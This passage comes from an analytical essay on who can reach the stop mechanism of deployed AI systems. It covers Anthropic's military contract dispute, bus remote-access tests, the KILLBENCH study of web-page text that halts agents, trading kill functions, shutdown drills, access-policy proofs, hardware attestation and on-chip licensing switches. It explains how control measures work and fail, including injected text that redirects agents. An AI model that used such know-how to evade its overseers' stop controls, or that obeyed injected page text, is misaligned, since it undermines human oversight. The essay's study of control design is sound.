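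The contract is a weaker form of control. A commander could ignore Anthropic's objection to an operation, and Claude would keep running. Anthropic might sue or refuse to supply the next model. A cautious contractor might also stop the work to avoid breaching its agreement, in which case Anthropic would have stopped Claude through the operator. None of these could reliably halt Claude in the middle of an operation, but a military that depended on the model would still have reason to worry about them. The department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

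The critics are right that Anthropic could influence what the military does with Claude. But they haven't shown that it could stop a running copy whenever it chose, which was the original accusation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change whether the department may exclude Anthropic without changing who can reach the model.

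### Hosted and customer-run copies

In June, after telling one court that it had no kill switch and before winning in the other, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone who used its hosted service. Its statement to the court could still be true, because it concerned Claude on military networks rather than the hosted service.

| | Anthropic's hosted service | Claude on military networks |
|---|---|---|
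| Who runs the model | Anthropic | The department or its contractors |
| Can Anthropic intervene in a request as it happens? | In some cases, through automatic safeguards | No |
| Who decides when a new model goes into use? | Anthropic | The department, after testing |
| Can Anthropic take the current model away? | Yes, within hours | No, though it can decline to supply the next one |

Who can reach the stop mechanism can therefore differ between deployments of the same model. A regulator who ordered Anthropic to stop Claude could expect the hosted service to go down that evening, but a copy on a military network would keep running. Anthropic would have to ask the department to stop that copy. Because Anthropic can't see the prompts, it might not know about a problem until someone reported it.

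The department wanted to be sure that its supplier couldn't interrupt an operation, and the evidence indicates that it couldn't. But people who fear what the military might do with Claude have lost a possible safeguard, because the company that knows the model best can't halt it.

The court record shows that customers can cut off their own staff quickly. On the day of the President's order, the Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked access to Claude. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools for all of its users, which takes no help from Anthropic. But these agencies only had to block their own employees' access, and the model could keep running for everyone else. Stopping Claude inside a military system in the middle of an operation could be much harder. The military must be able to do it somehow, since it or its contractors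 run the machines, but the litigation didn't establish which officer or contractor has the necessary login, or whether a commander in the field could reach that person in time.

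## What tests and drills can show

The Department of War could have checked for a connection between Anthropic and the department's servers without waiting for a lawsuit. A transport operator in Norway with similar worries about a supplier ran that kind of check on a bus.

### A bus inside a mountain

Ruter runs public transport in and around Oslo and has more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. According to a photo caption in Newsday, Ruter tested a Yutong bus in Sandvika, outside the city, in August 2025. The test took place inside a mountain, where rock blocks outside signals. Ruter compared a new Yutong with a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL to find out whether the cameras could send pictures out of the bus and whether the manufacturer could access the controls.

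Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras had no internet connection. Ruter lost interest in the VDL bus because it couldn't receive software updates over the air. The Yutong bus, which could receive them, had a Romanian SIM card, and the manufacturer could use the mobile network to access the bus's battery and power supply control system. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

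Ruter's testers found a route from Yutong, the manufacturer, to the buses' power supply. They apparently didn't send a stop command along it, which would probably have required Yutong's help or credentials. Ruter doesn't describe anyone stopping a bus, and EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* notes that it reported no actual shutdown. Some other accounts were less careful. Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) opens by reporting that the manufacturer could turn the buses off, and RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, says Yutong could disable them "at will".

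Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that the unit that handles data has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only functions such as comfort and diagnostics. The Danish transport company Movia told the Associated Press that the Norwegian findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

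Ruter and Yutong disagree partly about words. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the bus remotely, but a bus can lose power and stop without anyone driving it remotely. They do seem to disagree about whether an update could cut the power. Yutong could try to cut the power to a parked bus in front of witnesses. Success would settle the question, but failure would not, because Yutong would rather fail. A test by independent engineers using Yutong's credentials would be more convincing.

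The follow-up in Denmark used a weaker method. In September 2026, Movia released a review by the consultancy EY that gave Movia no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. Yutong scored 100% for "documented alignment" on software updates. EconoTimes points out that EY worked from questionnaires and documents and didn't test a bus. A review like that can find only the connections somebody has written down, so Birch might also score 100% even though it has forgotten its contractor's login.

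The same manufacturer can have different access in different countries. Singapore's transport authority says its twenty Yutong buses have no over-the-air capability, and the minister told parliament that someone has to update the city's buses on site with a cable. Britain's investigation agreed with Ruter that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible, according to RSIS. A few months later, the Transport Secretary assured a parliamentary committee that the 600 or so Yutong buses in England are updated in workshops, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Both British statements could be true, because a bus that is updated in a workshop might still accept changes over the mobile network.

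Ruter found in its test that the bus was easy to isolate because it has only one connection to the outside. In response, Ruter began building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could copy the method by putting the system on an isolated network, recording every address it tries to contact, and checking whether it keeps working. This might also expose the opposite design, in which a system halts when its supplier stops sending permission. Isolation wouldn't reveal a restriction trained into the model, though. Customers of a hosted service can't run the test because the servers belong to someone else.

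### Text that stops an agent

Some outsiders have no access to the server but control what the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can halt an agent that is using the page to do harm. The person placing the text must control a page the agent visits, but needs no login or help from the operator.

In one test, agents received 550 malicious requests in eight categories, such as harassment, cybercrime and collecting personal data, on seven websites built for testing. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model ran in three set-ups: an ordinary text agent, an agent that also sees images, and an agent whose operator had told it to ignore any stop signals on the page. A fourth set-up used a version of Qwen with its safety training removed.

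The stop text always appeared on the second page the agent opened. It was one of four kinds: a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimized to cause refusals, or a "learned" text, which another algorithm had picked from a hundred candidates for its ability to persuade agents that their task was illegitimate.

Some agents refused the request before they saw any stop text. Among the rest, the learned text immediately stopped an average of 47% across thirteen combinations of model and set-up. The direct command stopped 46%, the legal notice 23% and the optimized string 4%. The highest single result was 98%, for the learned text on a Grok agent that could see images.

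Stop rates varied widely between models. Across all four kinds of text, GPT-5.2 agents stopped 46% of the time and Gemma agents 9%. The texts were also less effective when the operator had told the agent to ignore stop signals, with the learned text working in only 16% of cases and the direct command in 8%. Among agents whose safety training had been removed, the learned text still stopped 39%, but the legal notice stopped almost none.

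The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same texts:

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 79% |
| Direct command | 53% | 1% |
| Learned text | 50% | 22% |
| Legal notice | 32% | 2% |
| Optimized string | 6% | 48% |

Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders garden hoses through the manufacturer's website. If the manufacturer put a stop text on its order page, it would have a fair chance of halting the agent at two in the morning instead of waiting until eight to telephone. The text would also turn away most other customers' purchasing agents, so the manufacturer would want to show it only when an order looked absurd.

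This access is unusual because anyone who can write to a page the agent reads has it. A competitor could use it to sabotage the wholesaler. The wholesaler could weaken it by telling the agent to ignore such text, and the manufacturer wouldn't know until the next truckload. Using it stops only one run of one agent, which the operator can start again.

The success rates are probably higher than an outsider would get in practice. Lee and colleagues made sure the agent always saw the text, whereas a real agent might skip the page or cut off the part that contains it. They ran each combination only once because of the cost, so small differences, such as 47% against 46%, mean little. They also measured whether the agent stopped, not whether stopping prevented the harm. They don't recommend any of the four texts as a finished safety device.

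### Stopping a trading algorithm

European financial regulators have required something much closer to reachability since 2018. Their rules specify in advance who can stop a trading algorithm, because one can lose large sums or disrupt a market in minutes.

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges they use. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which is the kind of information Hugging Face needed in July 2026.

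Article 2 requires that the firm's compliance staff always either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact with the people who do. This is the same distinction as between direct access and access through the operator, applied inside one company. Staff responsible for risk and compliance must also have enough authority to challenge the traders. A compliance officer who thinks an algorithm has gone wrong therefore shouldn't lose time finding out whom to call or persuading a trader that she has the authority to act.

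Compliance staff work for the firm, but a companion regulation also gives outsiders a role in stopping its trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges and other trading venues to be able to suspend a trader's or a member firm's access. The venue can act on its own initiative or at the request of the firm, the clearing member that handles its trades, the regulator or, in some cases, the central clearing house. After a suspension by the venue or the regulator, the venue can cancel the firm's unexecuted orders itself.

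A regulator can therefore stop a firm's trading on a venue by going directly to the venue's operator, even if the firm's staff are unreachable or unwilling to stop. None of the AI laws and bills described earlier gives officials a comparable second route. The closest equivalent would be a rule requiring a cloud host to be able to cut off the wholesaler's agent whenever a regulator asked.

Venues must also publish these policies, apart from some numerical limits that traders might exploit. So before anything goes wrong, an outsider can look up who may ask for a suspension. The rules apply whether or not an algorithm counts as AI, so a firm that lets an AI model place orders automatically must follow them.

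The testing requirements are less useful to an observer interested in access. Every year, firms must test whether their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live trading. A firm whose kill function works under that load could pass even if its compliance officer's contact list were two years old.

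Firms don't always follow the rules well. Britain kept a version of the EU's regulation for trading firms after leaving the EU, and its financial regulator reviewed firms' compliance in August 2025. The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the review lists unclear ownership of trade controls, inconsistent testing records and uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff. If nobody is sure who owns a control, reaching its owner quickly may be difficult. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance in February because national supervisors had diverged in how they supervise testing and governance, among other things.

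Kill functionality cancels only unexecuted orders, so the firm still owns whatever it has already bought.

### Rockets and robotaxis

Rocket launches are another example of an outside party having direct access to a stop mechanism. At Cape Canaveral, the range safety officer works for the military range, not for the organization launching the rocket, and can destroy a rocket that threatens people on the ground. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying. An Air Force officer sent the command that destroyed them, although the shuttle belonged to NASA.

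Before launch, range crews check that the rocket's receivers pick up the destruct command while the explosives are still disarmed. This tests most of the destruct system without destroying the rocket.

A test that only confirms that a stop command arrives doesn't show whether the system will then stop in time. When SpaceX's first complete Starship went out of control in April 2023, its automatic system fired the destruct charges, but the rocket took longer than expected to break up. Like Starship, many rockets now carry a computer that triggers the destruction itself, following rules set before launch, so outside control has moved from a person with a transmitter to the people who approve the rules.

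California requires driverless taxi companies to give police and firefighters a plan explaining how to reach the company's remote staff and how to deal with a vehicle that is in the way. From July 2026, a 2024 state law, A.B. 1777, also lets an emergency official send the company a message marking out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The official still depends on the company to act, but the law sets a time limit, unlike the proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act.

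A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how remote help can fail. The traffic lights went dark and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up.

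Tests on one car at a time could all have succeeded without revealing this. The blackout also shows that emergency workers sometimes need a car to move rather than stop, such as when a stationary taxi is blocking a fire engine.

### How much a successful drill proves

A drill is a rehearsed use of a stop mechanism. If a regulator calls Birch's emergency number and the agent stops within five minutes, the drill has succeeded. One success shows that the regulator could reach the stop on that occasion. Repeated drills can also put an upper bound on how often such attempts would fail.

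Suppose each attempt fails with probability p. The chance that n attempts in a row all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is large, a long run of successes is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run of n successes would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Drills, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
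|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Alder and Birch had each shut down their agents twice in public. By this measure, two successes don't rule out that the engineer would fail three times in four, and ten don't rule out one time in four. Getting the upper bound on the failure rate down to 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, which is almost five years for a company that drills once a month. One failure raises the number of drills required to 93.

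For the most hazardous launches, US rules require a rocket's flight safety system to have a design reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take 2,995 successes in a row. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so engineers combine tests of the parts with analysis of the design.

Drills are much better at finding gross failures. Suppose someone answers Birch's emergency number only during a forty-hour working week. A call at a random hour will go unanswered 76% of the time, and two random calls have a 94% chance of exposing the problem. The timing has to be random because a regulator who always calls at ten on Tuesday morning will get an answer every time.

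The table is valid only under several assumptions:

- **The drill resembles an emergency.** The chance of failure has to be the same in both.
- **The drills are independent.** Ten drills in one week with the same engineer on the same laptop are worth little more than one.
- **Every drill counts.** A company that fails half its drills can still publish ten successes if it leaves out the failures.
- **Success has a fixed meaning.** The time limit has to be set beforehand, or a stop that took forty minutes may turn into a success afterwards.

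An announced drill on a test system badly violates the first of these. The engineer knows the call is coming, so she is awake, logged in and possibly sitting next to her manager. The test system may accept a password that the live system doesn't, and it has no customers, so she has no reason to hesitate. Ten successes would still support a bound of 26%, but only on the failure rate of announced drills on the test system, not of unannounced stops on the live one.

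Emergencies can also break the independence assumption. An outage that makes an AI system misbehave might also disable the login page its engineers need to stop it, just as the blackout in San Francisco both disrupted the taxis and overwhelmed the people helping them. Drills on ordinary days won't show how often this happens, so some need to take place with something else already broken, such as the company's usual chat system.

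The bound also applies only to the person and route tested. If Birch's engineer succeeds 59 times, outsiders still won't know how likely the regulator is to get through at night, or that the contractor can log in.

### Drills on services that people need

Stopping a live AI system for practice can harm the people who use it. If a hospital books its operations through Birch's agent, a monthly shutdown could delay treatment, and a system that doesn't shut down cleanly might not restart. The financial rules address a similar risk by prohibiting firms' stress tests from affecting live trading and venues' tests of their recovery plans from interfering with it.

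An operator can run the drill in stages, stopping the agent for one region or for 2% of its users while the rest carry on. This uses the live system, real credentials and real staff. It doesn't show whether the operator can stop everything at once, which may need different permissions or affect systems that depend on the agent. In June, Anthropic had the reverse problem because it could cut off everyone but not just one group.

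A partial drill goes through every step except the last. The regulator calls, and the engineer answers, checks the caller's identity, logs in, opens the shutdown page and closes it again, so nobody loses service. A launch range does something similar when it tests its destruct signal with the explosives disarmed. The drill covers most of what can go wrong with access, but it can't show that the final command works or that the engineer would dare to give it.

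Stopping a separate test system is the safest option for users, and it does test the final command. It gives the weakest evidence about access, because the people and passwords may differ from those on the live system. The operator can reduce this problem by giving the test system the same login and on-call staff, but somebody then has to check that they match.

A fourth possibility is a decoy, a harmless agent that runs on the live system but serves no customers. The engineer has to use the real controls to stop it, but stopping it doesn't disrupt service to anyone. A decoy wouldn't show whether the same controls can stop ten thousand agents that are partway through their tasks.

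These designs work best together. A company could run partial drills often and at random hours, stop a decoy every month, and do a staged stop on live users once or twice a year, when demand is low. I don't think the objection justifies having no live drills. A hospital that can't cope with losing its booking agent for five minutes on a quiet Sunday, with staff standing by, will do much worse when somebody has to stop the agent without warning, so it is better off discovering the problem in a drill.

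Unannounced drills look like attacks. A stranger calls at night, claims to be an official and demands that the engineer shut something down. An engineer who obeys every such caller is a danger to the company, as the agent that erased its files for an impostor was to its owner. The regulator and the company therefore need to agree on a way for callers to prove their identity. Some of the drill calls should come from people who can't prove it, and the engineer passes those drills by refusing.

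### The missing AI exercise

No AI developer, cloud company or government appears to have published a shutdown exercise from 2025 or 2026 in which someone other than the operator started the stop. Companies may well have rehearsed in private. KILLBENCH isn't such an exercise, because the researchers ran the agents they were trying to stop. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models began with an outsider's order, but that order was real and not part of an exercise.

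Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. Regular drills would be a natural way to check whether companies were meeting this duty, and they could be simple. Once a month, at a random hour, an official could call Birch's emergency number, prove her identity, ask the engineer to stop a decoy and record how long it took. The first call might well be the most useful, since it would reveal that the number rings in an empty office. Twelve successes in a year would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 22%, which is modest evidence but better than anything outsiders have now.

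## What access-policy analysis and hardware attestation can prove

A regulator could call Birch's emergency number repeatedly without learning that a former contractor can also stop the agent. Ruling out such access requires examining the rules that determine who can stop the agent, and software already checks access rules for many cloud services.

### Turning access rules into logic

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, write policies that set which logins may do what to which resources. By default, nobody has access. An "allow" rule grants it, and a "deny" rule overrides any allow. Rules can depend on conditions, such as which network a request comes from.

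People easily misjudge how the rules in an access policy combine. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) gives the example of a university course whose policy lets everyone read the course files but denies students the exam answers, so anyone who isn't a student can read the answers.

Zelkova, the tool that Backes and colleagues describe, checks an access policy against every possible request. It translates the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A program called a solver then either finds an allowed request that breaks a stated limit or proves that none exists. Most development teams instead test particular cases, such as whether Alice can view a document, and AWS says this catches only obvious problems.

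Suppose Birch controls its agent through a cloud service with a "stop serving" command. It wants only its own logins to be able to give the command, and its policy has three rules:

1. Allow the on-call group to give the command.
2. Allow anyone on the office network to give it. (Birch added this after an engineer forgot her password.)
3. Deny it to logins from the contracting firm, whose staff often work in the office.

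Let G mean that the requester is in the on-call group, N that the request comes from the office network, C that the login belongs to the contracting firm, and E that it belongs to Birch. The policy allows a request if

(G or N) and not C

To look for outsiders, the solver adds "not E":

(G or N) and not C and not E

Everyone in the on-call group has a Birch login, so G can't be true when E is false, but N can. The solver therefore returns a request from the office network by a login that belongs to neither Birch nor the contracting firm. It can't identify the login's owner, but somebody at Birch may remember that an accounting firm rents two desks in the office and uses the same network, so any of its accountants could shut down the agent.

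Birch can fix this by limiting rule 2 to Birch logins on the office network. The formula becomes

(G or (N and E)) and not C and not E

No request satisfies the formula, so the solver has proved that this policy keeps outsiders from giving the command. The software company Stedi uses a solver to support a similar claim. Stedi's employees must be able to prove that the company's own accounts can never access customers' data, according to *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023).

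Backes and colleagues report that AWS runs Zelkova many millions of times a day and that 99% of its checks take under 160 milliseconds. The undecidability result does not prevent this, because each check concerns a fixed policy.

Birch still had to think of the right question. IAM Access Analyzer, which Amazon launched in December 2019, instead lists who has access. There are too many possible requests to list individually, since AWS account numbers alone have 10<sup>12</sup> possible values. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain how the tool groups requests using the values that appear in the policy. The list must cover every request the policy allows while being as specific and short as possible. For Birch's original policy, it would have two entries: the on-call group, and anyone on the office network. The second entry slightly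 overstates access, because rule 3 blocks the contracting firm, but it would prompt Birch to think about who uses the network. The tool runs again whenever the policy changes.

### What a proof about a policy leaves out

A proof covers only the policy analyzed. Suppose Birch had allowed the contracting firm's whole account to stop the agent. The firm's administrator could then give this access to any of the firm's staff without their names appearing in Birch's policy. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show that checking each policy separately and then combining the answers can give the wrong result in such cases. Their tool, which several AWS applications now use, tracks access passed from one account to another.

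A tool like this could find the login that Birch forgot to cancel, because the login is still in the policies. The tool couldn't find a password on a sticky note or a spare key to the server room.

The answer also depends on how "public" is defined. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, explain that Zelkova counts a policy as "public" if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. A policy that let in one small accounting firm might therefore not count as public.

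The logical model could also differ from the software that grants access. Amazon tested its model against that software and its documentation, and corrected the documentation where it was wrong. The software is closed-source, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Access-policy analysis may be less developed for other clouds. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) found a well-developed research literature on AWS tools but little research on Microsoft's Azure.

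The cloud host has Birch's policies, which an outside observer lacks. With Birch's consent, the host could run the check and give a hospital that relies on the agent only the result, for example that no login outside two named organizations can stop the agent.

### Signed statements from a processor

The hospital might still wonder whether the server is running the program that Birch described. Attestation addresses this with a cryptographically signed statement from the hardware about what software or configuration it is running.

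NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI, already has the main parts of hardware attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, a startup process that accepts only signed firmware, and reports that another processor can verify.

Suppose Birch publishes the program that receives stop commands, including its list of authorized keys. The server signs a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, and the hospital compares this with the fingerprint of the published version. If the fingerprint covers the list, adding a key changes the fingerprint, so the hospital could detect the new key without inside access. It would have to keep checking, because a signed fingerprint only shows what the server was running when it signed.

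Attestation shows which keys the program accepts, but not who holds them. If an official lends the regulator's key to a friend, the signed statement stays the same.

The hardware's protections can also fail. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting programs from the machine's owner. Ansari notes that the H100's protections were designed for sharing cloud machines safely and don't stop physical attacks on the chip. The versions covered in his review also couldn't protect a job spread over several AI processors, although NVIDIA had indicated that later products would be able to.

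### A chip that stops without permission

Attestation can describe a stop mechanism but can't stop anything. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building the stop into the processor. The proposed chip works only while it keeps receiving permission, because an "off" signal may never reach a chip that is offline in an unknown place.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling something the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

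1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero, so the logic it controls won't run.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to an authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number with a private key, which it keeps somewhere other than the chip.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the license matches its random number, so nobody can reuse an old license.
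5. If both checks succeed, the block increases its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one.
6. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly half a percent of an H100's transistors.

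**Who can stop it.** Whoever holds the private key can stop the chip by refusing to renew its license, and the owner can stop it by not requesting one. Inspectors could confirm which public key the chip accepts, and Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. He doesn't settle who should hold the private key, but suggests national regulators or the parties to an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise suggests that a regulator or treaty body issue the licenses. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would instead let the people an agent affects decide together whether it may keep running. A signed license would release computing power to the agent only if they gave it enough support.

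Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt every chip. A regulator who withholds the next license may therefore have to wait days for the current one to run out. Each license allows a set number of operations, not hours, so it lasts twice as long on a chip working at half speed. This might be fast enough to interrupt a training run that takes months, but it would be too slow to help the wholesaler whose agent is ordering garden hoses overnight. The one-minute messages that Nitzberg described would stop a system much sooner, but any network fault longer than a minute would stop it too.

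*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full-chip kill switch is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks.

Some other designs slow the chip instead of halting it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either. A RAND proposal that Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. That would cripple the training of a large model, but an agent that had been placing an order every minute might still place one every 100 minutes.

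### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari rates twenty hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate readiness as high, medium or low. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. The table combines these ratings with Amazon's evidence about policy analysis.

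| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Automated analysis of access policies | In daily use at AWS |
| A cloud host suspending a customer's access | In wide use |
| Controls at the data center, including switching off chips | High: no technological hurdles |
| Attestation built on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access to the chip | Requires research and development |
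| Off-switches inside chips | Requires research and development; low readiness, without even a working prototype |
| Several parties jointly authorizing a training run | Speculative; no prototype |

An outside party that wants to be able to stop an AI system soon should look to the data center or the cloud host. According to the institute's paper, shutting down a system confined to data centers is relatively straightforward, but it may not be possible once the system has spread widely to personal computers. It also requires finding the machines the system is running on, which could be very difficult, according to the paper. Expiring licenses would partly avoid that problem, because an authorizer can withhold a chip's license without knowing where the chip is. But an authorizer that doesn't know which chips the system is using would have to withhold licenses from every chip, including those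 doing useful work.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between eighteen months and four years to develop hardware controls of this kind, which would then take another four years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips will keep running in the meantime, some without any means of attestation. A version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could arrive sooner but would be open to physical attack. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year, and public documents suggested that the H100 had those features.

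Companies' public statements aren't always a good guide to what is feasible. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks on whether exported chips have been diverted, but not a way to stop the chips. NVIDIA's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's staff had privately said they could track the chips, though he had nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible*, 2026). In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense legislation (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

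### Splitting a key

Giving one outsider the power to stop a system is risky, since that outsider may lose the key or misuse it. Cryptography can divide the power among n parties so that any k of them can use it together, but no smaller group can.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a standard way to split a secret among several parties. If the secret is 7, for example, each party can be given a different point on the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The regulator gets (1, 10), the cloud host (2, 13) and the hospital (3, 16). Any two parties can work out the line from their points and recover the 7, but one party can't do it alone because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require three parties, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

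But whoever splits the secret this way has seen all of it, and two parties who recover it can each keep a copy. A stop mechanism can avoid both problems by giving each party its own key. Birch's engineers could keep their ordinary stop control, and Birch could add a second control that stops the agent when at least two of the regulator, the cloud host and the hospital sign a stop command.

An outsider could check who has access and how it is limited. Birch publishes the program, which contains the three public keys and the rule that two must sign, and the server attests that it is running this program. The observer then sends each party a new random number to sign. A valid signature shows that somebody with that party's key could use it that day, and the agent keeps running throughout the check. The published rule shows that none of the three keys can trigger this route alone. It does not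 cover other routes, such as Birch's own control, or show whether the regulator has given the hospital a copy of its key.

Choosing k involves a trade-off. Suppose each party has an 80% chance of answering a night call in time and a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a justified stop succeeds | Chance that enough keys are stolen for a false stop |
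|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two signatures instead of one makes a false stop about a hundred times less likely, but about one justified stop in ten would fail. This assumes each signer has an 80% chance of answering. No proof or attestation can show that a person will answer, so somebody has to measure the response rate with unannounced calls.

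With expiring licenses, the chips keep running only if enough parties sign each renewal. If k of n parties must approve, n − k + 1 refusals stop the chips. With five governments, that means three refusals under a majority rule and one under a unanimity rule. A majority rule would therefore reduce any single government's control over the off-switch, but a unanimity rule would let each government stop the chips alone. Ansari suggests that either rule could reduce single-party control. Failing to reply would have the same effect as refusing, and Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems.

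### A switch that attackers want

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that building a kill switch into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company's processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centers, so a malicious shutdown could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. NVIDIA compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the serious flaws researchers found in the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government access through keys held in escrow.

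Foreign governments have a related worry. China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. NVIDIA had sales to protect when it responded, but countries that import chips have reason to fear a remote switch under American control. Ansari describes such a switch as "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would find unacceptable. The US Department of War had much the same fear about Anthropic.

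Petrie's reply begins with how his design fails. Someone who steals the signing key can issue unlimited licenses, which keeps chips running when the authorizer wants them to stop. To shut chips down maliciously, an attacker would have to destroy the key or cut the connection to the authorizer. Petrie proposes several defenses:

- **Against theft:** several independent parties must cooperate to sign, and different batches of chips use different keys.
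- **Against destruction of the key:** the authorizer keeps encrypted backups in different places.
- **Against a broken connection:** licenses last for days, and they can arrive by satellite or on a storage device that someone carries in.

These defenses are sensible, but every backup is another thing to steal, and a longer license delays a justified stop. They also don't help much if the authorizer turns hostile, which is what an importing country fears. Sharing the authority among countries might help, but Ansari found no detailed design for doing so.

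Ansari argues that defenses against physical attacks should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, because no chip can withstand everything a state could try. He thinks a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a flaw slipped into a whole production run.

NVIDIA's warning about single points of failure therefore applies less to a split key, and its warning about secret backdoors doesn't apply to a switch the owner knows about. Its complaint that a hardware switch is permanent is harder to answer. Petrie wires the public key into the chip so that nobody can tamper with it, but this also means that nobody can replace it after a theft. A theft does less damage when the stop mechanism is in software. A thief with two of the three outside keys to Birch's agent could interrupt the hospital's bookings, but Birch could issue new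 keys and restart the agent the same day.

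## What auditors with inside access can check

Birch can replace a stolen key in a day, but only if somebody notices that the wrong person has it. An auditor with inside access can check for this directly by reading the company's live permissions, manuals and contracts, and by talking to the people who would have to stop the agent.

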